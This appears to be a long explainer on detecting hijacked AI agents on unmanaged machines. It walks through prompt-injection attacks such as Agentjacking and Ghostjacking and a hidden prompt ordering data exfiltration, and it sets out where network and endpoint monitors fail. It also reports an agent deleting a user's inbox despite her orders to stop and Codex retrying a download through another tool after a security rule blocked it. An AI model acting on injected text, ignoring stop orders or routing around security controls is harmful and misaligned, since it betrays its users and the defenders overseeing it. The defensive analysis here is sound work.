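# Monitoring AI agents on machines the defender does not control

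## AI agents, how they are hijacked, and who can see them

An AI agent is software in which a language model repeatedly chooses actions and tools carry them out. People use agents to write code, sort email, fill in web forms and run programs. Many agents run on the user's own laptop with all of the user's permissions, which makes them both useful and worth attacking. Someone who gets the right words in front of an agent can sometimes hijack it. A hijacked agent carries out an attacker's aims with its user's permissions. This can harm an employer, a website, the company that runs the language model or other internet users, who often have no authority over the machine the agent runs on. A defender is any of these parties that tries to detect or limit the damage, and the difficulty is finding out enough about a machine that belongs to somebody else.

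### The loop and where it runs

The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, defines an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A program around the model, called the harness, sends the model the user's request and a list of tools for actions such as reading a file or running a command. The model replies with a request to use one of them. The harness carries out the request, adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole text back to the model. It repeats this until the task is done or it reaches a stopping condition. The root of the security problem is that the user's request and everything the agent has read since then are in the same text.

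NVIDIA's *From Assistant to Adversary* says that agents that operate a computer do so with the same access and permissions as the signed-in user. It adds that nobody can confidently map an agent's path through a task beforehand, because the same request will probably lead to different steps each time. This makes it harder for a defender to learn what normal behavior looks like.

Where the program and the model run decides who else gets a look. There are three usual arrangements:

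- **Local program, remote model.** Claude Code, the coding agent of the AI company Anthropic, normally works this way. According to Anthropic's *Data usage*, the program runs on the user's machine and sends all prompts and model outputs over an encrypted connection.
- **Local program, local model.** The coding agent taracode runs its models on the user's own hardware, and taracode's *Data & Privacy* promises that prompts, code and responses never leave the computer. No outside model provider exists to notice anything.
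- **Agent in a provider's cloud.** Claude Code also has a web version. For this one Anthropic copies the user's code into a virtual machine that it manages, and routes all outbound traffic through a proxy that keeps an audit log.

Agents that run in the cloud are easier to monitor because the provider controls the machine. Most monitoring problems arise with agents that run on the user's own computer.

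### Instructions hidden in data

An attacker can hijack an agent without breaking into the computer it runs on, by hiding instructions in material the agent reads. This is called indirect prompt injection. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (David C, 2025) gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. A candidate adds hidden instructions to approve the application, and the model may well follow them. Documents, web pages, code comments and screenshots can all carry such instructions, according to *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for these attacks.

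*Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes three parties: a user with a legitimate task, an agent working on it, and an outside source the agent consults. The attacker controls part of what the source returns. The agent has to read the source to do its job, so it can rarely be kept away from text written by strangers. The source has no legitimate authority over the agent, but once its text enters the conversation, nothing reliably separates that text from the user's request.

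David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, traces this to how language models work. A model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from a single stream of text, with no separate channel for instructions. Databases once had a similar problem, called SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form could run as a database command. Engineers fixed it with queries that make the database always treat a user's input as data. David C thinks there is a good chance that prompt injection will never get an equivalent fix.

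The general pattern is older than language models. Hardy's 1988 article *The Confused Deputy* tells a nearly true story about a compiler (a program that translates source code) at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. The compiler had permission to write files in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system let the compiler overwrite the billing records because the compiler had permission to write there.

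No component had malfunctioned. The compiler drew its authority from two sources, the user and its own special permission, and had no way to keep them apart. This is why a privileged program that someone tricks into misusing its authority is called a confused deputy. Hardy's remedy was to give the compiler a distinct permission for each file, so that a user's request could use only the permissions the user had supplied. An agent on a laptop has the same problem, and it is harder to fix. David C calls language models "inherently confusable", which leaves designers to reduce the odds of an attack and limit the damage.

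A hijack needs no malicious file or stolen password because the user has already signed in, installed the agent and granted it access. The attacker only has to supply some sentences. A malicious program may arrive later, but the agent itself fetches it, much as it would fetch any other software.

### Agentjacking

Tenet Security's disclosure *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent*, published on 9 June 2026, shows the whole sequence on developers' machines. It involves Sentry, a service that collects error reports from its customers' software. A customer's website typically carries a public key that lets visitors' browsers submit these reports. By design, anyone who copies the key can submit them too.

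Tenet's researchers used such keys to file false error reports, written to look like Sentry's own advice on fixing a problem. Many developers connect their coding agents to Sentry through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for linking agents to outside tools. When a developer asked the agent to fix the outstanding errors, the agent retrieved the false report and ran the command it recommended, with the developer's full privileges. In the tests, this command fetched a package the researchers controlled. A criminal's package could have reached cloud keys, code-hosting tokens and the addresses of private repositories without the attacker directly accessing the victim's systems.

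The reported success rate of agentjacking is about 85%, but accounts differ on what that figure covers. *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* (Muncaster, 2026) gives it for the most popular agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. The Next Web's *Agentjacking* reports it as a result from controlled tests, and Forkast reports it for Claude Code alone. The figure is probably safest read as the rate at which one carefully made attack worked under Tenet's conditions.

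A broader test found much lower rates than Tenet's. *AutoRedClaw* (October 2026) ran 30 ordinary indirect injections, hidden in places like emails, files and web pages, against two coding agents. Codex followed seven of them (23.3%) and Claude Code followed five (16.7%), a gap too small to rank the two. Tenet's choice of injection helps explain its higher figure. It used a bug report that recommended a command, and a developer who asks for a bug fix expects the agent to act on such a report. Even the lower rates would be alarming if an attacker could try thousands of times at no cost.

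Tenet also counted 2,388 organisations with exposed keys, but an exposed key does not mean that anyone there has connected an agent to Sentry, and Forkast reports that only 71 of the organisations were among the million most popular websites. Hackread's *Agentjacking* provides better evidence, reporting that agents at more than 100 organisations ran the test code, including a technology company worth about $250 billion.

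Tenet notified Sentry on 3 June. According to press reports, which appear to rely on Tenet's account, Sentry acknowledged the problem and added a filter for the specific text used in the test, but declined to fix the cause, calling the problem "technically not defensible". The filter won't work for long because attackers can reword an instruction endlessly, as David C warns about blocklists in general. But Sentry's position is reasonable, since its business is to accept reports from strangers' browsers. The Next Web notes that support tickets and documentation carry the same risk.

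Tenet's boldest claim is that no existing security control detects the attack, because these controls look for unauthorised behaviour and "every action in the chain is authorized". The company has an interest in this conclusion. *Ex-Cisco researchers launch Tenet Security to lock down rogue AI agents* (Riley, 2026) covered its launch on 17 June, eight days after the post, which concludes that the attack can now be caught only inside the running agent. In August Tenet followed up with a related technique that it calls Ghostjacking. *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* (Coker, 2026) reported that Tenet considers half of the Fortune 500 vulnerable to it. There is some reason to doubt that existing controls all miss the original attack. A package that steals credentials has to open the files that hold them and send the contents somewhere, and those steps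 leave traces that a harmless test package need not leave. The weaker claim that the hijack itself breaks no access rule seems right.

### Agents on ordinary computers

Developers tend to know that they are running an agent and often have a security department, but in early 2026 agents spread well beyond developers. OpenClaw, a free, open-source agent released in November 2025, runs on the user's own computer and acts without waiting for a prompt. *How AI Assistants are Moving the Security Goalposts* (Krebs on Security, 2026), published in March, explains that OpenClaw is most useful when it has complete access to its user's digital life, including the inbox, calendar, files and chat apps. The careful way to run such a program is inside a virtual machine on an isolated network with strict firewall rules, but James Wilson, an editor at the security news show Risky Business, told Krebs on Security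 that "a lot of people are just spinning this up on their laptop".

Some users left OpenClaw's control page open to the internet. Jamieson O'Reilly, a professional penetration tester, found hundreds of these pages. A visitor to a misconfigured page could read every credential the agent held, then take data out through the agent's own connections, where it would look like normal traffic.

Other people got OpenClaw without asking for it. The makers of Cline, a coding assistant, used an AI agent to sort bug reports on GitHub, the code-hosting site. On 28 January an attacker filed a report with an instruction in its title, then exploited several other weaknesses to get a malicious package into an official Cline update. Thousands of systems ended up with a copy of OpenClaw that had full access. An inventory based on asking people what they had installed would have missed these copies.

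Large companies have since released personal agents to the general public, including Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots. Cybersecurity expert Hed Kovetz told CBS News in October 2026 (*Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?*) that he would love the help but does not trust any of them with his email or bank details. Many other people evidently do trust agents with this information.

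### Who can see what

Each defender watches from a vantage point, a place from which some of an agent's activity is visible, and the law limits what each may do there. The rules vary between countries, but the usual boundaries are roughly these:

| Defender | What it may usually install or inspect | What it can see |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | Security software and policies on managed devices (machines it administers), subject to employment and privacy law. On an employee's own computer, only what the employee accepts. | Programs, files and connections on managed devices. Elsewhere, only the use of company accounts and networks. |
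| Receiving service (the website or API on which an agent acts) | Its own servers and logs, and scripts in its own pages, sometimes only with the visitor's consent. It may not break into a visitor's machine. | Requests that reach it, and the account behind them if there is one. |
| Model provider | Prompts and outputs that pass through its systems, within its contracts and privacy law. | Much of what the agent reads and the actions the model chooses. Nothing from a local model. |
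| Network operator | Traffic on its own network. Wiretapping laws restrict the reading of content. | Addresses, timing and volume of connections. Usually not the encrypted content. |
| Public authority | Whatever a statute, warrant or court order permits. | Mostly records that others kept and hand over. The machine itself only after a lawful search. |

In the Sentry case, each defender would see a different part of the attack. An employer with software on the laptop could record that the agent had started a program. Sentry would have the false report and the agent's request for it. The model provider would receive the report's text and produce the reply that chose the command, which would probably give it the most revealing view. The network operator would see encrypted connections to familiar companies. The police would likely know nothing until someone complained. If the developer was working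 on a home computer, the employer would see only what the agent did with company accounts.

The model provider can also see past sessions only for as long as it keeps the data. Anthropic keeps Claude Code data from commercial customers for 30 days by default, and some enterprise customers can arrange for it to keep nothing. For consumers the period is 30 days, or five years if they let the company train on their data. Zed's *AI Privacy*, from the makers of a code editor, notes that providers retain data for safety reasons on certain models even where agreements otherwise forbid retention. Claude Code also saves a plain-text transcript of each session on the user's own disk, by default for 30 days. This transcript is an excellent record of a hijack, but most defenders are not allowed to access the machine that holds it.

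David C advises organisations to log a model's tool use and its full input and output, and to investigate failed calls, since attackers usually need several tries. This is sensible advice for whoever runs the agent, but a website that the agent visits has none of those logs.

### Three tasks and two error rates

People tend to conflate three tasks when they talk about "detecting" hijacked agents, and each needs different evidence. The first is noticing that an agent exists, which requires the defender to tell its activity from a person's or an ordinary script's. The second is linking the agent to a person or organisation that someone could warn, block or hold responsible. The third is recognising that the agent has been hijacked, which requires some grounds to think that its actions serve someone other than its user.

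Success at one of these may help little with the others. A developer's agent requested error reports from Sentry through the developer's own connection, so Sentry could tell which customer was asking, but nothing in the request showed that the agent was about to run a stranger's command. The same problem can arise without an attacker. In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of safety and alignment at Meta, watched OpenClaw mass-delete her inbox while she typed messages telling it to stop, and she had to run to the computer to halt it. The mail service could have seen the same series of deletions from her account whether she had wanted them, the agent had malfunctioned or someone had hijacked it.

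Any detector for these tasks makes two kinds of mistake, and two rates measure them. For hijacking, they are:

- True-positive rate = attacks the detector flags ÷ all attacks
- False-positive rate = harmless activities the detector flags ÷ all harmless activities

A detector's true-positive and false-positive rates are informative only together, since a detector that flags everything has a perfect true-positive rate. The share of alarms that are real also depends on how rare attacks are. Suppose a provider handles 100,000 agent sessions a day, attackers have hijacked 10 of them, and its detector has a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. It will catch nine of the hijacked sessions and flag about 1,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. An employer can follow up an alarm by examining the laptop, but a website that gets the same alarm about a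 stranger's computer has to decide from the requests alone.

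## Watching the network: what firewalls assume and what encrypted traffic shows

Defenders have monitored networks for signs of compromised computers for decades, and there is a good case for looking for hijacked agents the same way. An organisation can do this without installing anything on the machines that use its network. One monitor at the office's internet connection covers every device behind it, including visitors' laptops, forgotten test servers and any copy of OpenClaw that arrived in a bad software update. The evidence is also hard to tamper with. An attacker who controls a laptop can delete its logs or switch off its security software, but stolen files still have to leave the laptop as packets, the small units in which networks carry data. The monitor records those packets on equipment the attacker does not control.

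Monitoring of this kind does catch intrusions. Darktrace, which sells it, describes a probable intrusion into Macs between March and May 2026, part of activity that Microsoft links to North Korea. The warning signs were unusual encryption characteristics, abnormal software identifiers in web requests, and connections to servers that nothing on the network had contacted before. In the most advanced cases, automatic blocking disrupted the outbound connections while investigators worked. Darktrace's account does not show how many intrusions its product missed, but a connection to a server new to the network is a sensible reason to look at a machine.

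A network monitor only works if it is on the traffic's path. A laptop drops out of view when its owner takes it home or switches to a phone's hotspot, unless company software routes its traffic back through the office. Websites and model providers never get this view of a machine's traffic.

### Five assumptions and a false bug report

A firewall sits between networks and applies rules about which connections may pass. Defences built around firewalls have traditionally relied on five assumptions:

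- A network has an inside and an outside.
- Defenders can list the bad destinations.
- Defenders can read the traffic.
- An authorised account means an authorised intention.
- Attacks bring in foreign code.

Agentjacking, in which a false error report on Sentry led coding agents to run a stranger's package, puts pressure on all five.

The division between inside and outside works poorly against this attack. The attacker never contacted the victim's network, because the developer's agent collected the false report from Sentry over an ordinary outbound connection. Firewalls let replies to outbound requests through because the web would not work otherwise.

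A blocklist of known bad destinations would not have helped much either. The agent contacted its model provider, Sentry and a source of code packages, all of which a software company normally has to allow. The exception is the server that receives the stolen credentials. A blocklist won't include a server the attacker has just rented, but a monitor that looks for new destinations, as Darktrace's does, might well detect it.

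In some workplaces, the employer can read encrypted traffic by installing its own certificate on managed devices, which lets a proxy decrypt the traffic, inspect it and encrypt it again. The proxy could then inspect the false report, but Tenet had formatted it to be, in Muncaster's account, visually identical to Sentry's own template. A filter could search error reports for commands that install packages, but genuine advice on fixing errors also contains many of these commands.

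The agent also used the developer's account and permissions. According to The Next Web, Tenet calls this the "Authorised Intent Chain", although the developer had authorised only the access and nobody had authorised the intent. Tang and Saadé (2026) argue in *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem* that existing rules for the internet assume human users, discrete transactions and fairly static software. With an agent, they argue, accountability no longer attaches to "a single click, command, or moment of authorization". Here, the developer approved a request to fix some errors, and the agent chose everything after that.

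The assumption about foreign code holds up best, because a stranger's package does arrive on the laptop. But developers download packages all day, and Ghostjacking, one of the attacks in Tenet's August follow-up, needs no foreign code. When Cloudflare's firewall blocks a malicious request to a company's website, it logs the request, including the header in which the requesting program identifies itself. SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections* explains that Tenet's researchers hid instructions in this header, disguised as a security scanner's findings. They then had an agent review the blocked requests. To fix the supposed problem, the agent changed the company's DNS records, which direct its web and email traffic, so that they pointed to the attacker.

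Coker quotes Tenet as saying of the firewall that "that block is what carries the attack in". A monitor on the company's network would record an employee's computer connecting to Cloudflare, as it presumably does every day. The attack worked nine times out of ten against Claude Code running the model Sonnet 4.6. Tenet found at least 48 organisations with a potentially susceptible Cloudflare setup, six of them confirmed Fortune 500 companies. Its claim that half of the Fortune 500 is vulnerable goes far beyond that count, and seems to be based on how many of those companies use the affected products.

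### Zero trust and what still works

The boundary between inside and outside the company network was already weak before AI agents arrived. Employees took their laptops home, and companies moved their email, files and source code to cloud services, so much of the work stopped crossing the office network. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), written for the US standards institute NIST, sets out an alternative to relying on that boundary. The organisation checks each request for a resource according to who is asking, from what device and for what, and does not trust a device just because it is on the company's network.

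This fixes a weakness, because an intruder who gets into one office computer can no longer move freely to the others. It does little against Agentjacking, where the right developer was using the right laptop to reach a permitted service, so every check would pass. David Mytton, chief executive of the security company Arcjet, writes in an SC Media column that a gateway can inspect traffic without accounting for the business rule that makes an action safe or unsafe. He still thinks network controls matter, but that they aren't enough on their own.

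An allowlist, which permits a short list of destinations and blocks everything else, is an old network control that remains very useful. Coker reports that Tenet's first recommendation in August was a firewall rule, denying outbound network access by default, which "alone stops the attacker's download and the data leak", although Tenet claims that no existing control detects Agentjacking. Tenet also released a free tool, agent-jackstop, that applies the rule to Claude Code and the coding agent Cursor. In an interview in *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (Zorz, 2026), Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, also includes network limits among the controls for such agents.

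Allowlists suit agents with narrow jobs. An agent that files invoices might need only the company's mail server, its accounting service and a model provider. The firewall then blocks any attempt to reach a fourth destination, and the attempt is a strong sign that something is wrong. A general coding agent is harder to confine because it reads documentation from across the web and installs public packages. An allowlist that includes a public package registry may also let in an attacker's package, although it can still stop the package from sending credentials to an unknown server.

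An allowlist also restricts only where traffic goes, not what the agent does there. The Cloudflare attack needs access only to Cloudflare, which would be on the list. The gateway that enforces the list can also have flaws. Tenet found that Claude Desktop's outbound gateway accepted an access token that an attacker had planted in a document, which let data out of a supposedly closed environment. Anthropic patched this before Tenet's talk.

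### What encryption leaves visible

Most web traffic now uses TLS, a protocol that encrypts the connection between a program and a server. The monitor loses the content of the traffic but keeps quite a lot else:

- **Addresses.** Packets need a destination address to arrive. If a model provider has its own range of addresses, a connection to that range is a strong hint that someone is using its models, though not necessarily through an agent.
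- **DNS queries.** Before connecting to a website, a computer asks a DNS server for the address that goes with the site's name. Anyone on the path can read the query unless the computer encrypts it separately, as many browsers now can.
- **The opening message.** A TLS connection begins with a ClientHello, in which the program lists the encryption methods it supports and usually names the site it wants.
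- **Sizes and timing.** Encryption hides the words in a message, but not roughly how long it is or when it was sent.

The ClientHello helps identify software because different programs support different methods. JA3, a technique that Salesforce engineers published in 2017, takes five items from the message (the TLS version, the encryption methods, the optional extensions and two settings for elliptic-curve cryptography) and condenses them into one short code. Chrome began shuffling the order of its extensions in 2023, so a single browser could produce many JA3 codes. JA4, a newer technique, sorts the lists first, which removes the effect of shuffling.

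These codes are weaker evidence of an agent than they may seem. They mostly identify the networking library, and a coding agent often uses the same library as many ordinary programs. An agent that works through Chrome has Chrome's fingerprint. A program can also copy another program's ClientHello.

The site's name is becoming harder to see. Bortzmeyer (2026), in *RFC 9849 : TLS Encrypted Client Hello*, explains why it has been visible. A server may host many sites, and it must know which one the visitor wants before it can choose the certificate used to set up encryption. Programs have therefore sent the name unencrypted, which is bad for privacy and has helped censors in countries such as Russia.

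*TLS Encrypted Client Hello* (Rescorla, Oku and colleagues, March 2026), an internet standard, solves this by encrypting the ClientHello with the server's public key. The program can get that key through DNS, under a companion standard announced in *RFC 9848 on Bootstrapping TLS Encrypted ClientHello with DNS Service Bindings* (RFC Editor, 2026). It then sends an encrypted ClientHello that names the real site inside a readable one that names only a shared entry point, such as the hosting company that serves thousands of sites.

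Encrypted Client Hello hides which of a host's many sites an agent is visiting, but not the IP address, packet sizes or timing. The outer message still lists encryption methods, so defenders can still compute JA3 and JA4 fingerprints from it. If a site has its own IP address, that address reveals much of what the name would have. An employer can turn the feature off on managed devices, but that doesn't help defenders monitoring a network of devices they don't manage.

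### Recognising agents by their rhythm

Packet sizes and timing can reveal a lot even when traffic is encrypted. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes AgentPrint, a system that uses encrypted traffic alone to guess which agent a person is using. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) tried to recognise both individual language models and the tasks of whole teams of agents.

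AgentPrint treats a session as a list of packets, each with a time, a direction and a size. It divides the session into 1,800 equal slices of time. For each slice *j* and each direction *d*, incoming or outgoing, it calculates two numbers:

- N_d(j) = the number of packets
- B_d(j) = the total size of those packets in bytes

The resulting grid of numbers goes to a convolutional neural network, a kind of model often used to recognise images. The traffic patterns can be quite distinctive. For example, an agent that makes pictures first produces a text description, and its traffic then pauses before a large burst.

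Pouryousef and colleagues instead calculated 168 statistics for each chat, such as the typical gap between packets, and gave them to a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees. The most useful statistics described bursts, which are runs of consecutive packets in one direction. Using only the burst statistics, the random forest identified the model 94.2% of the time.

The studies report different scores. AgentPrint's F1 combines precision (the share of guesses for a given agent that are right) with recall (the share of that agent's sessions that the system finds):

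F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Zhang and colleagues average this over all agents. Balanced accuracy, the main score in the 2026 benchmark, is the average recall over all categories, so a common category cannot dominate the result.

| | AgentPrint | Benchmark: single chats | Benchmark: teams of agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the classifier guesses | Which of 50 agents someone is using | Which of ten models is replying | Which of ten kinds of task a team is doing |
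| Capture point | Three cloud machines running a web browser | Client-facing network interface | Internal connection within one machine |
| Data | 7,311 sessions, plus 428 with other agents | 60,000 chats from 60 prompts | 2,838 runs by teams of two to five agents |
| Classifier | Convolutional neural network | Random forest | Random forest |
| Headline result | F1 of 0.866 | 97.7% balanced accuracy | Up to 90.7% accuracy |
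| Harder test | 0.812 with unfamiliar agents included and only the main connection visible | 69.5% after rewording the prompts | 52% when agents coordinate in an unfamiliar way |

AgentPrint's result is impressive, but all 50 of its agents were custom GPTs, specialised versions of ChatGPT that run on OpenAI's servers, so the traffic was between a browser and a website. The agents that cause most of the trouble here run locally and call their models and tools directly from the user's machine.

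The test conditions also favored the classifier. The researchers wrote prompts to trigger each GPT's special abilities, discarded short text-only replies and assumed that a person used one agent at a time with no other browsing mixed in. A more realistic test included GPTs outside the list of 50, and the score fell only to 0.848. But those GPTs supplied about one session in eighteen. On a real network, nearly everything would come from outside the list, since OpenAI's store held more than 755,000 GPTs in October 2024.

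The ten main models in the 2026 benchmark were open ones that the researchers ran themselves, although its title includes "Cloud". The agent teams all used one small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on the researchers' own server. Their traffic was recorded on the loopback interface, through which a computer sends data to itself, so a monitor elsewhere on the network would see none of it. However, a real monitor would have the addresses, which are very useful, and the researchers withheld them.

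Some of the benchmark's headline figures are higher than its detailed results. A closer analysis of the single chats gives 95.7%, not the headline 97.7%, and the detailed results for teams are 85.3% and 86.0%, depending on how the agents coordinate. These are still far above the 10% expected from guessing. The classifier scored 92.2% when the researchers increased the number of candidate models to 20.

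The drops in accuracy on the harder tests matter more. Adding instructions around each prompt cut model recognition from 93.2% to 69.5%, although the requests meant the same thing. Task recognition fell from 83% to 52% when the classifier was trained on teams that coordinate in one way and tested on teams that coordinate in another. The classifier had partly learned patterns specific to one setup. A defender's classifier would probably need frequent retraining, because agents, models and the software that serves them keep changing.

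A monitor might do better with a pattern specific to local agents. Because the harness resends the whole conversation at every step, its uploads should grow as a task goes on. In the benchmark, the most informative statistic for recognising a team's task was the size of the bursts that agents sent to the model, which hints at this pattern. The pattern would at least help to separate an agent from a person typing short questions into a chatbot, but it would not help with a local model.

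Even a perfect traffic classifier would identify only a connection, but the defender wants to know which program opened it and on whose behalf. Devices in a home or office often share one public address, so a monitor outside the network may be unable to tell them apart. A monitor inside the office can usually trace a connection to a laptop, but not to one of the programs on it. The same methods can also expose the topics of people's conversations, which harms privacy even if security doesn't improve.

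Neither study had a category for hijacked agents, so their classifiers could not label an agent as hijacked. The Sentry attack shows why adding the category might not be enough. An agent fixing a real error fetches the report, consults the model, perhaps installs a package and consults the model again. A hijacked agent can do all of this in the same order and at much the same pace. The main difference on the network is one extra upload, probably a small one, when the package sends out the credentials. The unfamiliar server that receives them is a better clue than the order or timing of the agent's actions, but an attacker can remove that clue by sending the credentials through a service the company already uses.

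## Sensors on the device

When a hijacked agent leaks data through a service the company already uses, a network monitor may record only that a laptop contacted a familiar address. Software on the laptop could record that a package the agent had just installed made the connection, seconds after opening a file of credentials. Endpoint security companies and many systems researchers therefore want to monitor agents from the device, which is the only place a defender can find out which process acted, for which user, and what happened after the model replied.

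Writing for Microsoft, Shteinberg (2026) argues in *The next frontier in endpoint security* that local agents run as ordinary processes and leave security teams with little context for working out what they did. Hernández and Lo Prete (2026), in *AI coding agents are running on your machines*, argue that a manipulated agent may switch off its permission prompts and other safety controls, because these run inside the agent program. They think monitoring belongs at the level of the operating system, and they work for Sysdig, which sells such monitoring.

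### How EDR follows an agent

Endpoint detection and response (EDR) is security software that records a computer's activity and flags or blocks suspicious patterns. It organises its records around processes (running programs). When one process starts another, the EDR sensor records the new process's number, its parent's number, the user account, the full command and the time. Linking every process to its parent produces a process tree. The sensor then attaches later events, such as a changed file or a new connection, to the process responsible.

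An agent's process tree grows quickly. Hernández and Lo Prete recorded a session in which the agent went around its loop five times in 10 seconds. Each time, it started a shell (a program that runs typed commands), ran one command and returned the result to the model. The developer saw a single response, but the kernel, the core of the operating system, received 64 requests to run a program.

EDR compares the tree with a set of rules. Some rules check a single event, and others also check the processes that led to it. Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* (2026) describes a rule that fires when a process decrypts the passwords and cookies saved in a browser. In one case, the tree ran from Claude Code through a shell, a browser automation tool and Node.js to PowerShell, which decrypted the data. In a separate case, OpenAI's Codex tried to download Python with a Windows certificate tool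 that attackers often misuse for downloads. A rule blocked it several times over ten minutes, so Codex tried a different Windows tool, and another rule blocked that. Sophos considers the first case almost certainly harmless, and the attempted download in the second case was from Python's official site, so false alarms are a serious problem for these rules.

When a developer starts an agent, the agent starts a shell, and the shell starts a package, all three run under the developer's account because a new process normally inherits its parent's account. Elastic's *13 million tool calls* concludes that EDR cannot distinguish an agent's commands from the developer's. That is true of each command taken alone, but a defender who knows which process is the agent can still use the process tree to separate them.

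Finding that process takes some work for each product. Claude Code and Codex each run as their own program, but Google's Gemini CLI runs inside Node.js, which many other programs also use. An Elastic rule collects the identifiers of known AI tools and looks for them among the ancestors of every process that triggers an alert. Security Risk Advisors' *The AI Attribution Problem, Now With Queries* (2026) instead assigns scores, with 90 to 100 for actions performed by the Claude program itself or an obvious agent process. Virtual machines complicate this. Anthropic's Claude Cowork runs in one, so a virtual machine service may stand between the agent and what happens on the laptop.

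Even a complete process tree can leave the purpose of the activity unclear. In July 2026 Elastic investigated a Mac on which a Claude Code session had published a local service to the internet through a free tunnel, logged in to it from outside and installed background jobs to keep the tunnel open. One rule fired on the background jobs and others on the connections, but no rule covered the whole sequence. Elastic's analysts could not decide whether somebody was administering their own dashboard remotely or something worse was going on. The user's conversation with the agent might well have settled the question, but EDR had not recorded that conversation.

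### AgentSight: joining words to actions

Tools that log an agent's prompts miss what its commands do, and tools that log system activity miss the reason for it. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) calls this problem the semantic gap. The program it presents, also called AgentSight, records both prompts and system activity without any change to the agent. It uses eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small programs inside the kernel after the kernel has checked that they are safe.

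AgentSight collects two streams of records:

- **The intent stream** contains the text that passes between the agent and the model. The agent encrypts this text before sending it, usually by calling a shared library such as OpenSSL. AgentSight places probes on two of the library's functions, `SSL_write` and `SSL_read`, and copies the text just before encryption and just after decryption. Model replies often arrive in fragments, which AgentSight puts back together.
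- **The action stream** contains what the agent and its descendants do. A program has to ask the kernel to start another program, open a file or make a connection, and these requests are called system calls. More probes record them. A filter in the kernel discards calls from unrelated processes, which would otherwise swamp the record.

AgentSight then has to work out which words led to which actions. It uses three clues:

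- **Process lineage:** the action came from the agent or from a process descended from it.
- **Timing:** the action followed a model reply within a short window, set at 100 to 500 milliseconds.
- **Matching arguments:** a filename, web address or command in the reply also appears in the system call.

Suppose the model asks to install a package, and 200 milliseconds later a shell under the agent starts the installer with that package's name. Timing, the matching name and process lineage all link the installation to the agent. If the package then waits a minute before opening a file of cloud keys, the timing no longer matches, and the model never mentioned the file, so only lineage still links the theft to the agent.

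Finally, AgentSight gives the joined record to a second language model and instructs it to act as a security analyst. This observer model returns an explanation and a confidence score.

Zheng and colleagues tested this on one prompt injection. They asked an agent to download and build a program whose instructions linked to a web page with a hidden prompt. The prompt told the agent to send `/etc/passwd`, which lists a Linux machine's user accounts, to an outside server, and presented this as part of the build. AgentSight captured 521 events and merged them into 37. The observer model gave a high-confidence attack score because the actions did not fit the agent's stated goal.

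This shows that the method can work, but one attack isn't enough to estimate a true-positive or false-positive rate. The attack was also fairly easy to detect, since building a program doesn't normally involve sending a list of users to a stranger. Installing a package to fix an error, as in Agentjacking, is much closer to what the developer asked for. The observer model also reads the attacker's text, so an attacker could try to mislead both models at once.

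The other two case studies were about wasted effort. In one, an agent kept repeating a web search with the same faulty arguments. In the other, 3,153 merged events from six coding agents showed that locked files had delayed some of the agents.

The probes slow the agent only slightly. Zheng and colleagues ran Claude Code on three tasks, three times each with AgentSight and three times without. With AgentSight, it took 3.4% longer to study a code repository, 4.9% longer to write code and 0.4% longer to compile a project, an average of 2.9%. The observer model adds its own overhead, which they describe as a key challenge.

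A bigger concern is that probes on encryption functions can miss some traffic. A program that carries its own encryption code may need specially placed probes. An agent that uses a local model may reach it over an unencrypted connection, which never calls the encryption functions. The system-call probes would still work in both cases, but the defender would see only the agent's actions, without the text it exchanges with the model.

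### Agent-Warden: following files

Process lineage also fails when an agent writes a file that an unrelated program picks up later. Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Warden*, deal with this by marking files as well as processes. The result is a provenance graph, a record of which process started, wrote or read what. The agent's process begins with a mark, and four rules spread it:

- A marked process passes its mark to any process it starts.
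- When a marked process writes to a file, the file gets the mark.
- When any process reads a marked file, that process gets the mark.
- When a marked process ends, its parent gets the mark.

With 1 for marked and 0 for unmarked, each event updates one item:

new mark of target = old mark of target OR mark of source

When a process writes a file, the process is the source and the file is the target. When it reads one, they swap roles. The mark belongs to the kernel's internal record of the file, so renaming the file doesn't remove it.

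In a test by Cui and colleagues, an agent started a script that wrote a temporary file, and another process renamed the file. A monitoring script that the agent had not started then launched a program that read the file. Langfuse, which logs agents from inside the application, could not follow the chain after the renaming. Agent-Warden rebuilt the whole chain in all 30 runs for each of its two ways of storing marks, on both types of processor tested. It slowed the test workloads by 0.2% to 3.5%. The researchers had designed the chain to exercise their rules, so the result shows that the software follows those rules reliably, but not how many real attacks it would reveal.

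The rules err on the side of marking too much. A text editor that opens one marked file becomes marked, and so does everything it saves afterward. On a laptop where an agent writes code all day, the marks could spread to most of what the developer touches. A mark therefore means only that the agent may have influenced the program or file.

Agent-Warden does not record prompts or network connections, and it misses some faster ways of reading and writing files, including memory mapping. Restarting the computer erases the file marks. Its telemetry is reliable only if the attacker has not taken over the kernel, because an attacker who has could forge it.

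### Records from the agent program

The agent program already has much of the information that AgentSight has to reconstruct. Several agents offer hooks, which are points in the loop where the agent runs another program and gives it a description of what is happening. A hook can fire when a session starts, before a shell command runs or after the agent edits a file. Before some actions, the agent waits for the other program to return *allow*, *deny* or *ask*. If it returns *ask*, the agent asks the user to confirm the action.

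Elastic's security team used hooks to record what the coding agent Cursor did on employees' computers. A script of about 280 lines returned *allow* every time and logged each event. A typical entry includes the time, user, computer, model, session and a command, such as one that runs a project's tests. In the first two months after a rollout in May, Elastic collected more than 13 million events from over 1,100 machines.

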